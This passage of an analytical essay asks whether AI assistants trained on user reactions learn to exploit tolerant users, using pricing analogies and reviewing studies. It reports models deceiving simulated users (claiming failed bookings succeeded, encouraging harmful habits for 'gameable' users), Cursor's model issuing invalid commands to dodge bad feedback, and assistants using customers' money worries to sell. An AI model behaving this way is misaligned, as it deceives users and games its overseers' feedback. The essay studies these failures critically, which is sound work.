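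An extra advertisement earns the company what the advertiser pays. If the listener is close to subscribing, the irritation may also persuade them to pay the monthly fee. The policy therefore moves advertisements from listeners who will never subscribe to those who are close to subscribing.

Older people and those in higher-income areas would be more likely to get extra advertisements. Younger people and those in lower-income areas would more often get the lightest load. (One sentence in the working paper reverses the income pattern, but the accompanying explanation and the welfare results both support this version.)

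The extra advertisements would therefore go mainly to people who are willing to pay to escape them, rather than to those who mind them least. A patient listener who would never subscribe might hear fewer than before. Whether a company targets tolerant people depends on what it wants from them. An insurer wants customers to stay at a higher price, whereas Pandora would gain when the listeners it targeted gave up on the free service and started paying.

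Pandora did not adopt the policy. Goli and colleagues evaluated it using the half of the listeners whose data they had not used to train the model. The original experiment had, by chance, given some of these listeners the setting the policy would have chosen for them. The researchers weighted the results for those listeners to account for the different sizes of the experimental groups, then estimated what would have happened if everyone had received their chosen setting.

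*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, published in *Marketing Science*, found that personalizing the ad load for each Pandora listener would raise subscription profit by 7 per cent with about the same amount of advertising. Pandora would have needed about 22 per cent more advertisements to gain as many subscribers by giving everyone the same larger load. An earlier version of the paper gives the same results.

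Consumer welfare would fall by an average of 2 per cent, with larger losses for older people and those in higher-income areas, though about 41 per cent of listeners would be better off. The welfare estimate is less certain than the profit estimate, which is based on what people in the experiment did. The researchers inferred welfare from a model of how people chose between leaving, listening with advertisements and subscribing, and a different model could give a different answer.

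### When different prices help customers

Charging people different prices can also bring in customers who would otherwise go without. Suppose a service costs nothing to provide, and 70 customers value it at 10, 15 at 8 and 15 at 6. A company that has to charge everyone the same price does best by charging 10, which earns it 700 and excludes the last 30 customers. If it can recognise the first group, it can charge them 10 and the other 30 customers 6. It then earns 880, everyone gets the service, the 15 customers who value it at 8 each gain 2, and nobody is worse off.

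Goli and colleagues cite theoretical work by Varian and by Cowan, who showed that price discrimination can improve welfare when it increases the amount sold. They also summarise a large pricing experiment that Dubé and Misra ran at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. Personalised prices increased profits by about 10 per cent and reduced consumer surplus by less than 1 per cent. Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. The experiment shows that personalised prices need not hurt customers much on average. The two percentages have different bases, so they aren't enough to establish that the company gained more than its customers lost.

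The FCA looked for signs that insurers' pricing had made insurance more widely available. If it had helped people on low incomes afford cover, insurers should have earned lower margins on those customers. Instead, they earned higher margins on buildings and contents insurance from people with incomes below £30,000 than from people with higher incomes. But the FCA had price records only for people who were already insured, so it couldn't see whether discounts had attracted some people who would otherwise have had no insurance, or whether high prices had driven others away.

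The argument about access is also weaker for renewal prices than for first purchases. A discount can bring in someone who couldn't otherwise afford the service, but a person who has renewed five times already has it. Charging that person more can widen access only if the company uses the money to help someone else.

A record of what a customer has accepted also differs from other customer data in its effect on competition. The FCA points out that personal prices can strengthen competition if rival companies can also recognise the most profitable customers, because each company then tries to win them with a better offer. If only the current provider can recognise them, its rivals don't know whom to approach. Any insurer can ask for a customer's age, address and occupation, but only the current one knows that the customer accepted five price increases in a row. Similarly, another company wouldn't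 know that Daniel had put up with a year of thin summaries, so it would have no reason to single him out for a better offer.

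## Evidence from assistants and recommenders trained on user reactions

Insurers built models to predict which customers would stay. A company that trains an AI system on users' reactions may end up with a similar ability in its system without intending to, because a system that can tell users apart can often earn more reward. The clearest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to give harmful advice to a susceptible minority and sound advice to everyone else. No study found so far has reproduced this result with real users. Several studies have since examined live products, and some of those products had learned other undesirable behavior.

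### How a model learned whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used a larger model to write roughly 128,000 opening situations. In each conversation, another language model played the user and rated the small model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the model on both groups, had the updated model talk to new simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

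At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could game. In the therapy setting, they described a habit such as gambling or stealing and approved of replies that encouraged it. After training, the model told a pharmacist that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money was clever. In a political setting, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views. In an advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

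In the fourth setting, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. They reacted badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of booking by asking, for example, whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. These users rated bad service highly because they didn't know it was bad, much as some insurance customers renewed at high prices without knowing the prices were high.

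The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in another model family, Gemma 2, including a 27-billion-parameter model more than three times the size of the original.

Williams and colleagues then returned to the therapy setting and made only some of the users gameable. Each user came with a short record, like the notes some chatbots keep between conversations. The records of gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other records implied that the users made their own decisions. The model learned to target the gameable users even when they made up only 2 per cent of users.

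A small example shows why so few gameable users are enough. Suppose they rate a harmful reply 9 and a sound one 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 6.96, and one that gives everyone harmful advice earns 2.14. A model that gives each group the reply it rates higher earns 7.04. This is only 0.08 more than sound advice for everyone, but the reward includes no penalty for treating the groups differently, so training can still favour it. A developer who watched only the average rating would hardly notice the change.

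The model could also learn which users to target when their records didn't describe them as gullible. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the records differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red approved of harmful replies and users who liked blue did not. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, possibly because the description "gullible" made it more careful at first.

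In another version, all users began the same way, and the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of those with other users. Because the model had to guess, it was also harmful to some people who merely resembled gameable users.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when this required misreading what the user had written. It often showed a willingness to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. Training had not included written reasoning, so the model had not learned these justifications directly.

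### Why the remedies and the tests fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data, which contains examples of better and worse replies to a wide range of requests. The added data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. One likely reason is that general safety examples don't cover users with the traits the model had learned to exploit.

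The second remedy was a filter, in which a separate language model read each conversation and removed it from the training data if the small model had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

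In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This happened even though the filter had access to the error and its instructions classed hiding errors from users as deceptive. Steering is harder to recognise than a false claim about a booking because a question about the weather looks like ordinary helpfulness. Users would also soon discover that they had no ticket, but might never realise that the model had discouraged the trip to avoid admitting an error.

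The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. There it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the mostly borderline ones that remained. Removing the worst examples doesn't help much if the rest still reward milder forms of the same behavior.

Standard tests missed most of the change. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. Another measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics becomes kinder when the user claims to have written it. A third test measures toxic language. Models trained on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the differences disappeared.

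The tests contain quiz questions and poems, but no users with the traits that trigger the harmful behaviour. Using them to look for that behaviour is like checking an insurer for price walking by asking for a quote as a new customer. Adding safety data improved the test scores but left the harm in the therapy setting largely unchanged, so a company could add this data, see better scores, and release a model that still harmed the same people.

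A company can do better by having another model judge replies to the kinds of users who appeared in training. In the experiment, this method detected open encouragement of harmful habits well, but subtle steering much less well. Outsiders can't easily run this check because they don't know which users the company trained on.

### How far the simulated results carry over

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some features of their experiment were artificial. Real booking tools don't always fail, and people who take up a risky habit don't reliably give their chatbot better ratings afterwards. The researchers wanted to show that training on feedback could produce this behaviour, and did not try to estimate how often it happens.

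The written traits made the gameable users unusually easy to find. With the ratings in the example above, a harmful reply earns a higher expected rating than a harmless one only if the user has at least a 56 per cent chance of being gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a cue must be about 61 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise the chance that high. A record that describes the user as gullible can do this, but a passing remark probably can't. The follow-up experiments used subtler cues, but half of their users were gameable, so they don't show that a model can find a rare group from weak cues.

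*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from one week in December 2025. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In fewer than one in a thousand, the assistant confirmed delusions, made things up, or otherwise risked seriously distorting the user's view of reality. When the risk of distortion was moderate or severe, it most often came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already believed. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, often with the user's encouragement.

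Some people do seek agreement that may harm them, as the simulated users did. But the analysis doesn't show that the assistant learned to agree with them from their reactions. People in a crisis also don't necessarily give gameable feedback, because many would welcome honest advice.

Some evidence also comes from real people. Williams and colleagues discuss a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its raters about the answers to factual and programming questions. Because paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, it can learn what fools raters in general but can't identify which ones are easiest to fool.

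For a user like Daniel, the most important limitation is that the experiment discarded seven-eighths of the conversations because their ratings were neither very high nor very low. A user who quietly put up with a mediocre reply would usually have had no effect on training, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to exploit people who don't object.

### Assistants trained on live reactions

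Companies have also trained assistants on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its assistant to win heart reactions. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. It trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined those predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to reward the assistant.

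The researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in how heavily training weighted hearts. The helpfulness scores came from a separate model trained on expert judgments.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
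| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant learned to imitate these endings rather than to please users. It said goodbye more often, and the version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes did so at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

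A reward for keeping people talking would instead push an assistant to delay goodbyes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot that plays characters, whose developers released or tested 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. They chose training examples using predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They treated another message as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfying. But a user who was about to leave and replied only because the character asked one more question would look just as satisfied by that measure. The developers did not use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and they describe how to do so well as an open question.

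They also compared versions by how much people used them over one week, which is probably too short to detect the kind of gradual loss that Pandora saw.

Meta's experiment treated silence in the opposite way from the system built by Hao and colleagues. Users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand, and training counted the rest as replies they hadn't loved. An assistant trained this way isn't rewarded when users silently put up with poor answers. Companies choose how to count silence, and that choice determines whether training rewards exploiting patient users.

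Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. This suggests that the assistant learned to exploit, or at least satisfy, users' wish for warmth. But Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user, so their results don't show whether the assistant treated the users who were easiest to charm differently.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update brought a similar problem to a much larger product. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the new reward based on users' ratings had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Meta's researchers saw the same kind of trade-off, with helpfulness falling when they gave more weight to hearts. In both cases, users' reactions could do damage even if they had some value, because they replaced part of a better signal.

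OpenAI could withdraw the update within days partly because the flattery was easy to see. Many people received it and could show one another examples. If the update had flattered only the 2 per cent of users who liked it most, far fewer people would have complained, because those users would have had little reason to.

Models can also learn to flatter without being trained on users' reactions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which automated judges scored a model's replies for qualities such as supportiveness and courtesy. When the scoring rules described these qualities as agreeing with the user or avoiding conflict, training made the model more sycophantic. An assistant's flattery is therefore not in itself evidence that a company trained it on users' reactions.

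People who dislike flattery may also come to tolerate it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who thought the flattery was manipulative and added, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Other users stopped chatting and used the assistant only for practical tasks. A system that recorded only whether people kept talking would count the lonely user as a success.

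### Cursor's model and the work it avoided

Jackson and colleagues reported gains from live training in Cursor's comparison on real users of Composer 1.5. The assistant's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3 per cent faster. Together, the first two results suggest that the assistant improved. Fewer complaints alone could mean that more users had given up complaining, but people are less likely to keep code that doesn't work.

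But Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback. To read a file or run a program, it has to issue a command in the correct form. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad examples. Composer also avoided bad feedback in a subtler way, by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

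Composer avoided tasks on which it might do badly, apparently regardless of who asked, so it was evading feedback but not yet exploiting tolerant users. To exploit tolerance, it would have to avoid work more often for the users least likely to object. Cursor reports no sign of this, but doesn't describe checking for it either.

Evasion could turn into exploitation fairly easily. Some users might answer a string of needless questions without complaint, while others might send an angry message after the first. A model that could recognise the patient users from their earlier messages would lose less reward by putting off their work than by putting off the work of impatient users.

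Such a change would also be harder to notice. Cursor caught the original problem because the overall share of responses with edits was falling. If the model made half as many edits for a patient 5 per cent of users, and everyone made the same number of requests, the overall number of edits would fall by only 2.5 per cent. An engineer could easily mistake that for ordinary variation.

Cursor also rewards its models for doing less work, as the company in Daniel's story does. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), simulated training for a later model included a penalty for long reasoning, extra commands and additional turns. Each extra step adds a smaller penalty than the one before, which encourages the model to be quick on easy tasks while still working at length on hard ones. The penalty is sensible because users don't like waiting and computing time costs money. It depends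 on the work done, not on who asked for it. But if training combined such a penalty with live reactions, the model would lose the least reward for quick, careless work when users rarely complained.

Jackson and colleagues also say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A version trained on one firm's reactions could usefully learn that firm's coding habits, but it could also learn how much poor work the firm's programmers tolerate.

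### Recommenders that record reluctance as interest

A recommender can count reluctance as approval even without a conversation. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who opens a video that looks appealing, watches for a while, and realises that it isn't what they wanted. The paper calls this behaviour tolerance, although "concession" is a closer description. Many recommenders record the click and treat it as a success.

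The researchers ran two online surveys through a large Chinese community of software developers and received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. After they removed people who weren't aware of recommender systems in their daily lives, 5,556 and 2,879 remained. Of these, 94 per cent said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second survey, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated, felt annoyed or felt they had wasted their time after spending a long while on something that turned out not to interest them.

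People also said the usual signals were misleading. Ninety per cent agreed that clicking on a product without buying or saving it meant they weren't truly interested, and 88 per cent said the same of skimming a video much faster than usual. Seventy per cent said they would eventually stop using the platform if such disappointments kept happening.

That last figure is a poor forecast of what people would do. The question asked them to imagine a platform that consistently disappointed them, and they could say they would leave without having to do it. When Pandora played its listeners one more advertisement an hour, total listening fell by only about 2 per cent. The respondents also came mainly from a technical community. The surveys are better evidence that people often click on things they don't want than that they will leave because of it.

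Zou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in records from Taobao, a shopping platform, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. For each platform, they used two pairs of consecutive weeks, with about 143,000 Taobao users and 26,000 Kuaishou users in each pair. On Taobao, they counted how many items each person clicked without buying them or saving them for later. On Kuaishou, they measured how much of each video people watched. People who clicked more of these items, or watched more of each video, in the first week were more likely to be less active in the second.

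The Taobao result may partly reflect how the researchers measured activity, because they used clicks to measure both tolerance and activity. Someone who normally clicks on 20 items a week might click on 100 while looking for a sofa. Most of those clicks don't lead to a purchase, so the person seems to have tolerated a lot that week. The next week they have their sofa and click on 20 items again, which looks like a loss of interest even though they may have enjoyed the search and found what they wanted.

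The Kuaishou measure has a different weakness. It counts a video as tolerated if the person watched a smaller share of it than their own average. Even someone who loved every video would watch a smaller share of some than their average, so the measure would still count those as tolerated. Comparing people with their own habits helps separate impatient viewers from bored ones, but it can't establish that a viewer didn't want a particular video.

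The records therefore fit the idea that unwanted recommendations drive people away, but they don't prove it. In a field test, retention did rise slightly when a video platform stopped counting short views as full interest. The evidence more strongly supports the conclusion that a system that treats every click as interest will recommend more of what people merely tolerate, and will misjudge the most tolerant users the most.

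The same mistake could lead to escalation if the recommender kept lowering the quality of what it showed to people who went on clicking. Zou and colleagues show how a platform can misread reluctant users, but they didn't test whether it then gives those users worse recommendations than it gives other users.

### Assistants with something to sell

An assistant can use users' circumstances against them without learning from their reactions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher and mentioned that money was extremely tight. Without other instructions, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's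 lack of money as the reason.

Jiang and colleagues repeated this with 540 invented situations, such as choices about insurance, housing and medical care. They first identified which of two options a model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as whether the customer wrote that money was tight or that it was not an issue.

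This design separates targeting from ordinary salesmanship. Suppose the instruction raises the share of replies that use the customer's finances as a selling point from 1 to 15 per cent when money is tight, and from 1 to 5 per cent when it isn't. The increases are 14 and 4 percentage points, so the targeting effect is the difference, 10 points.

Across the nine open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for customers with money worries and 6.7 points for customers who wrote that they were very anxious. Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the option they were told to sell, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money worries to do it. They typically offered anxious customers relief and told customers short of money that an expense was a saving or an investment.

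The models did not exploit every weakness. They used a customer's lack of knowledge slightly less often than a customer's expertise, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. The models also differed from one another. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the option. GPT-5.4-mini used money as a selling point less often when customers were short of it, and it advised one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The newest Gemini model in the study showed effects of about 20 points for both distress and money worries.

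People may not notice when an assistant works against them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If a company trained a sales assistant on both sales and satisfaction ratings, both signals might therefore reinforce behaviour that harmed its customers.

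A trained detector recognised exploitative sales replies with 79 per cent accuracy from the reply alone, and 83 per cent when it also had the customer's message. But when the assistant had hidden instructions to sound neutral, standard detectors did little better than chance at identifying whether a business had told it to promote anything. Training detectors on examples of such concealment improved their performance considerably.

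These are all examples of targeting rather than escalation. The assistants responded to a single message and had no history with the customer, so the study doesn't show whether a sales or negotiating assistant would ask for more from someone who had already made a concession.

To exploit tolerance as Daniel's assistant does, an assistant has to learn from users' reactions, count reluctant acceptance as approval, and treat more tolerant users worse than others. The table shows which of these conditions each case provides evidence for. No case provides evidence for all three.

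| Study or case | Learns from reactions | Counts reluctant acceptance as approval | Treats some users worse | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Yes, those who approve of harmful replies | Simulated |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | No, silence counts against a reply | Not tested | Real |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Yes | Possibly, when users keep talking | Not reported | Real |
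| GPT-4o update | Yes | Not known | Not known | Real |
| Jackson and colleagues | Yes | Possibly, when users don't complain | Not reported | Real |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Probably, with clicks and short views | Not tested | Real |
| Jiang and colleagues | No, follows instructions | Not tested | Yes, in 12 of 15 models | Invented |

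## When adapting to a tolerant user is exploitation

The prediction that assistants will learn to give their most tolerant users worse service rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Tolerance is a lasting trait.
2. A user's conduct reveals it.
3. The training objective gains when the system takes more from those who accept it.
4. Training finds this strategy.
5. Nothing binds the system's later behaviour.

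The conclusion follows only if all five are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about a third. Even if the prediction is right, some of the adaptation will be good service, so we also need a way to tell which part is exploitation.

### Does patience last?

Daniel may be patient only in busy weeks. Suppose a thin summary gains 1 point of reward by saving computing time, and a complaint takes away 4 points. Thin summaries then increase the average reward whenever the chance of a complaint is below 25 per cent. If a typical user complains 40 per cent of the time and Daniel 10 per cent, a thin summary loses 0.6 points on average with the typical user and gains 0.6 with Daniel. But if Daniel's rate is 10 per cent only in busy weeks, which make up half the year, and 40 per cent in the others, his average is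 25 per cent and giving him thin summaries all year gains nothing on average.

The evidence is mixed on how stable such traits are. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI agent could share in imagined situations. People's choices were fairly consistent within a given context, and a model predicted them with 85 per cent accuracy. But the model reached 67 per cent without the person's earlier choices, so much of its accuracy didn't depend on knowing the individual. Imagined situations also can't show whether someone's patience lasts for months.

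Exposure can change what users tolerate, too. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Cautious people giving up on the agent early may explain some of this difference. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had worried about permission requests at first and "stopped caring" once they became familiar. Tolerance can also fall. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that people who get constant deference from a chatbot may become less tolerant of disagreement.

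The best reply is that a user's patience only has to last until the system can use what it has learned. If an assistant can tell from Daniel's messages that he is rushed, it can do less work that same day, and it would gain the 0.6 points in every busy week. A system can also create some of the tolerance it later exploits, if people get used to poor service. The objection is therefore much stronger against systems that rely on records from months ago than against those that adapt within a conversation.

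### What silence reveals

Many users do speak up. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to classify 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai. It found friction in 49.7 per cent of them, and in 78.7 per cent of those the user actively tried to fix the problem. In about 11 per cent of all conversations, there was friction and the user made no such attempt. The researchers saw only grouped data, so they couldn't tell whether the same few people kept quiet each time.

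A quiet user may also be satisfied. Ratings rarely show whether this is so, since only 1 to 3 per cent of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to earlier work cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). The text of a conversation helps only a little. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote politely about a refund, thanked the support agent, and then rated the service 1 out of 5. A language model estimating satisfaction from the transcripts caught only 31 per cent of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Working from users' messages, the best detectors averaged about 33 per cent precision, compared with 18 per cent for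 guessing.

Other users keep quiet because they haven't checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reported that it had changed the code to fix an error, but the error was still there when the user reran the program. A user who hadn't rerun it would have seemed satisfied. Even explicit approval can be misleading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40 to 67 per cent of the overreaching actions an agent asked them about, depending on how the permission system worked.

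But a system can adapt to a user's silence without detecting the reason for it. It faces no penalty for doing less work when users don't object, whether they are satisfied, resigned or unaware, and silence after earlier thin summaries helps predict silence after the next one. Users' past behavior is therefore enough to predict who is unlikely to object, but it doesn't show who minds. Such adaptation alone doesn't show exploitation, because the satisfied users may have lost nothing they wanted.

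### Loyalty and the score

Developers have good reasons not to want their systems to exploit tolerant users. A customer who stays for years is worth far more than the computing time saved on a summary, and a reputation for careless work also drives away people who never received any.

These reasons apply to the developer, but training shapes the system according to its score. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that most practical recommenders optimise each recommendation to each user separately, which significantly reduces the long-term value users get. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to show the full effect of extra advertisements, so a score based on a week's reactions would have missed most of it.

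Some people may not penalise worse answers at all. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates from people's choices between answers that 16 per cent of users put no weight on accuracy, as scored by a judge. Given two otherwise similar answers, one with a perfect accuracy score and one with a 7, a user with average tastes would choose the more accurate one only 57 per cent of the time. Many of these people presumably want accurate answers but can't easily tell which ones are.

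Measuring loyalty better would help users who might leave. It would help Daniel less, because he probably won't leave, just as insurers' interest in keeping customers did little for those who renewed every year. Still, the incentive to give him thin summaries depends on developers choosing to reward the system for saving computing time. If the reward in the example gave no credit for that, thin summaries would never raise it, however patient Daniel was.

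### Would training find it?

Training may produce cruder tricks first. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye, and Cursor's learned to ask needless questions, apparently to everyone. A strategy aimed at a few users is harder for training to find because it adds so little to the average reward. If 5 per cent of users are like Daniel, giving only them thin summaries raises the average by 0.03 points, which ordinary variation between users could easily hide.

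Williams and colleagues got a model to single out 2 per cent of its users, but the users were simulated and came with notes that described them as gullible. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) is closer to Daniel's problem. It tested how often assistants leave out information that a user needs for a decision. Gemini's omission rate was 16 per cent with no memory of the user and 64 per cent when its memory contained a certain preference. The rate hardly changed when the preference was one item in a long memory, though a long memory without the preference also raised the rate, to 40 per cent. Notes saying that the user had a low income, had left school at 15, had dyslexia or spoke English as a second language made much less difference, at most 8 percentage points in any model.

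So a remembered line about a user can already make an assistant's work for that person less thorough. But the line recorded a preference, and the study doesn't show that an assistant can infer from a lack of complaints which users will tolerate omissions. This premise has the least support of the five, because nobody has yet shown that training on real users' reactions produces a strategy aimed at tolerant users.

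### What holds the system back

Users can switch to another assistant, and some do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who tried to turn off the flattery, felt that the settings made the model less intelligent, and stopped using AI for emotional matters. But switching does little for people who like what they are getting. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people's preference for a sycophantic assistant did not weaken when they could choose a neutral or a challenging one. Switching also doesn't help Daniel, because he never sees the better summary.

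Users' complaints may achieve less than they seem to. In conversations from a public site for comparing chatbots, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that 56.6 per cent of genuine apologies by the assistant only deflected the complaint. A user who gets an apology but no better answer has little reason to complain next time.

But "nothing binds" is too strong. The ban on price walking constrained British insurers, and a rule or a product design could do the same for assistants. The evidence supports the narrower claim that switching and complaining are weak protection for a tolerant user. People can decide to make this premise false, which distinguishes it from a claim about human patience.

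### Where the economic analogy breaks

Unlike the Soviet planner, who reasoned from last year's output to this year's target, an assistant may have no concept of tolerance. It could learn in training to give shorter answers to polite messages simply because doing so was rewarded. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model could identify which users to mislead from their favourite colour alone. Someone looking for bad intentions in the company or the model might therefore find none, and would do better to examine how users fare.

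The developer and the model are also different parties, whereas the planner who learned what a factory could produce also set its next target. When an assistant does thin work, its score can rise while its developer loses customers, which gives the developer a motive to stop it that the planner lacked. But a developer could also sincerely promise to treat patient users fairly and still release a model that doesn't, because the promise doesn't change what the model is rewarded for. The company in the pricing example could keep its promise directly because it set the price itself.

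Most users don't act strategically either. In the economic models, much of the damage comes from people hiding what they can bear, which leads factories to produce too little and customers to refuse purchases that would have suited everyone. Daniel doesn't hide what he will tolerate. With assistants, we should expect less of that waste and more harm to the people who concede, because they don't get the better terms that strategic customers win by threatening to refuse.

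Finally, an assistant may change what its users want and what they will accept, which makes it much harder to say when it has treated them well. The planner in the standard model could find out a factory's capacity but couldn't change it.

### When the system changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

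Standard training methods score every outcome with a single reward function, as if a person's preferences never changed. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each step.

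In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate seeing one at −100, but after seeing one he would rate each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every step by his initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believes the theories, the system will work to keep him believing them, even if he later changes his mind.

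Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people may not want, and others are so restrictive that the system can hardly act. The strictest rule allows only a policy that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

Daniel's case has the same structure. If the assistant's thin summaries have lowered his expectations, he may tell the company he is happy, and his answer will partly reflect those lowered expectations.

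*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to separate the two. It compares how people's preferences change under a recommender with how they would change if items were chosen at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. In simulations, a recommender that learned to maximise long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One penalised for shifting preferences away from this baseline avoided that and still kept users engaged. For tolerance, the natural baseline is what the user would have come to accept from an assistant that had never adapted to their patience.

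### Three questions

These difficulties suggest a test with three questions. Would the user endorse the treatment if told the reason for it? Is it worse than a comparable new user would get? Does it benefit the user or the system's score?

The reason for a treatment matters as much as the treatment itself. Daniel might be glad of short summaries "because you said you were in a hurry" but object to the same summaries "because you never complain". To get an answer the assistant hasn't influenced, a company could describe the treatment and the reason to people with similar needs who haven't had it, and ask whether they would object. Their answer should count unless the user overrules it after seeing both versions, such as a thin summary beside a full one. This lets users change their minds, unlike the rule that always trusts the initial Bob.

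A comparable new user asks for the same thing, has expressed the same wishes and pays the same price, but has no record of tolerating poor service. The comparison also has to exclude cues that the system could use in place of that record. Otherwise a new customer who writes as politely as Daniel would get thin summaries too, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

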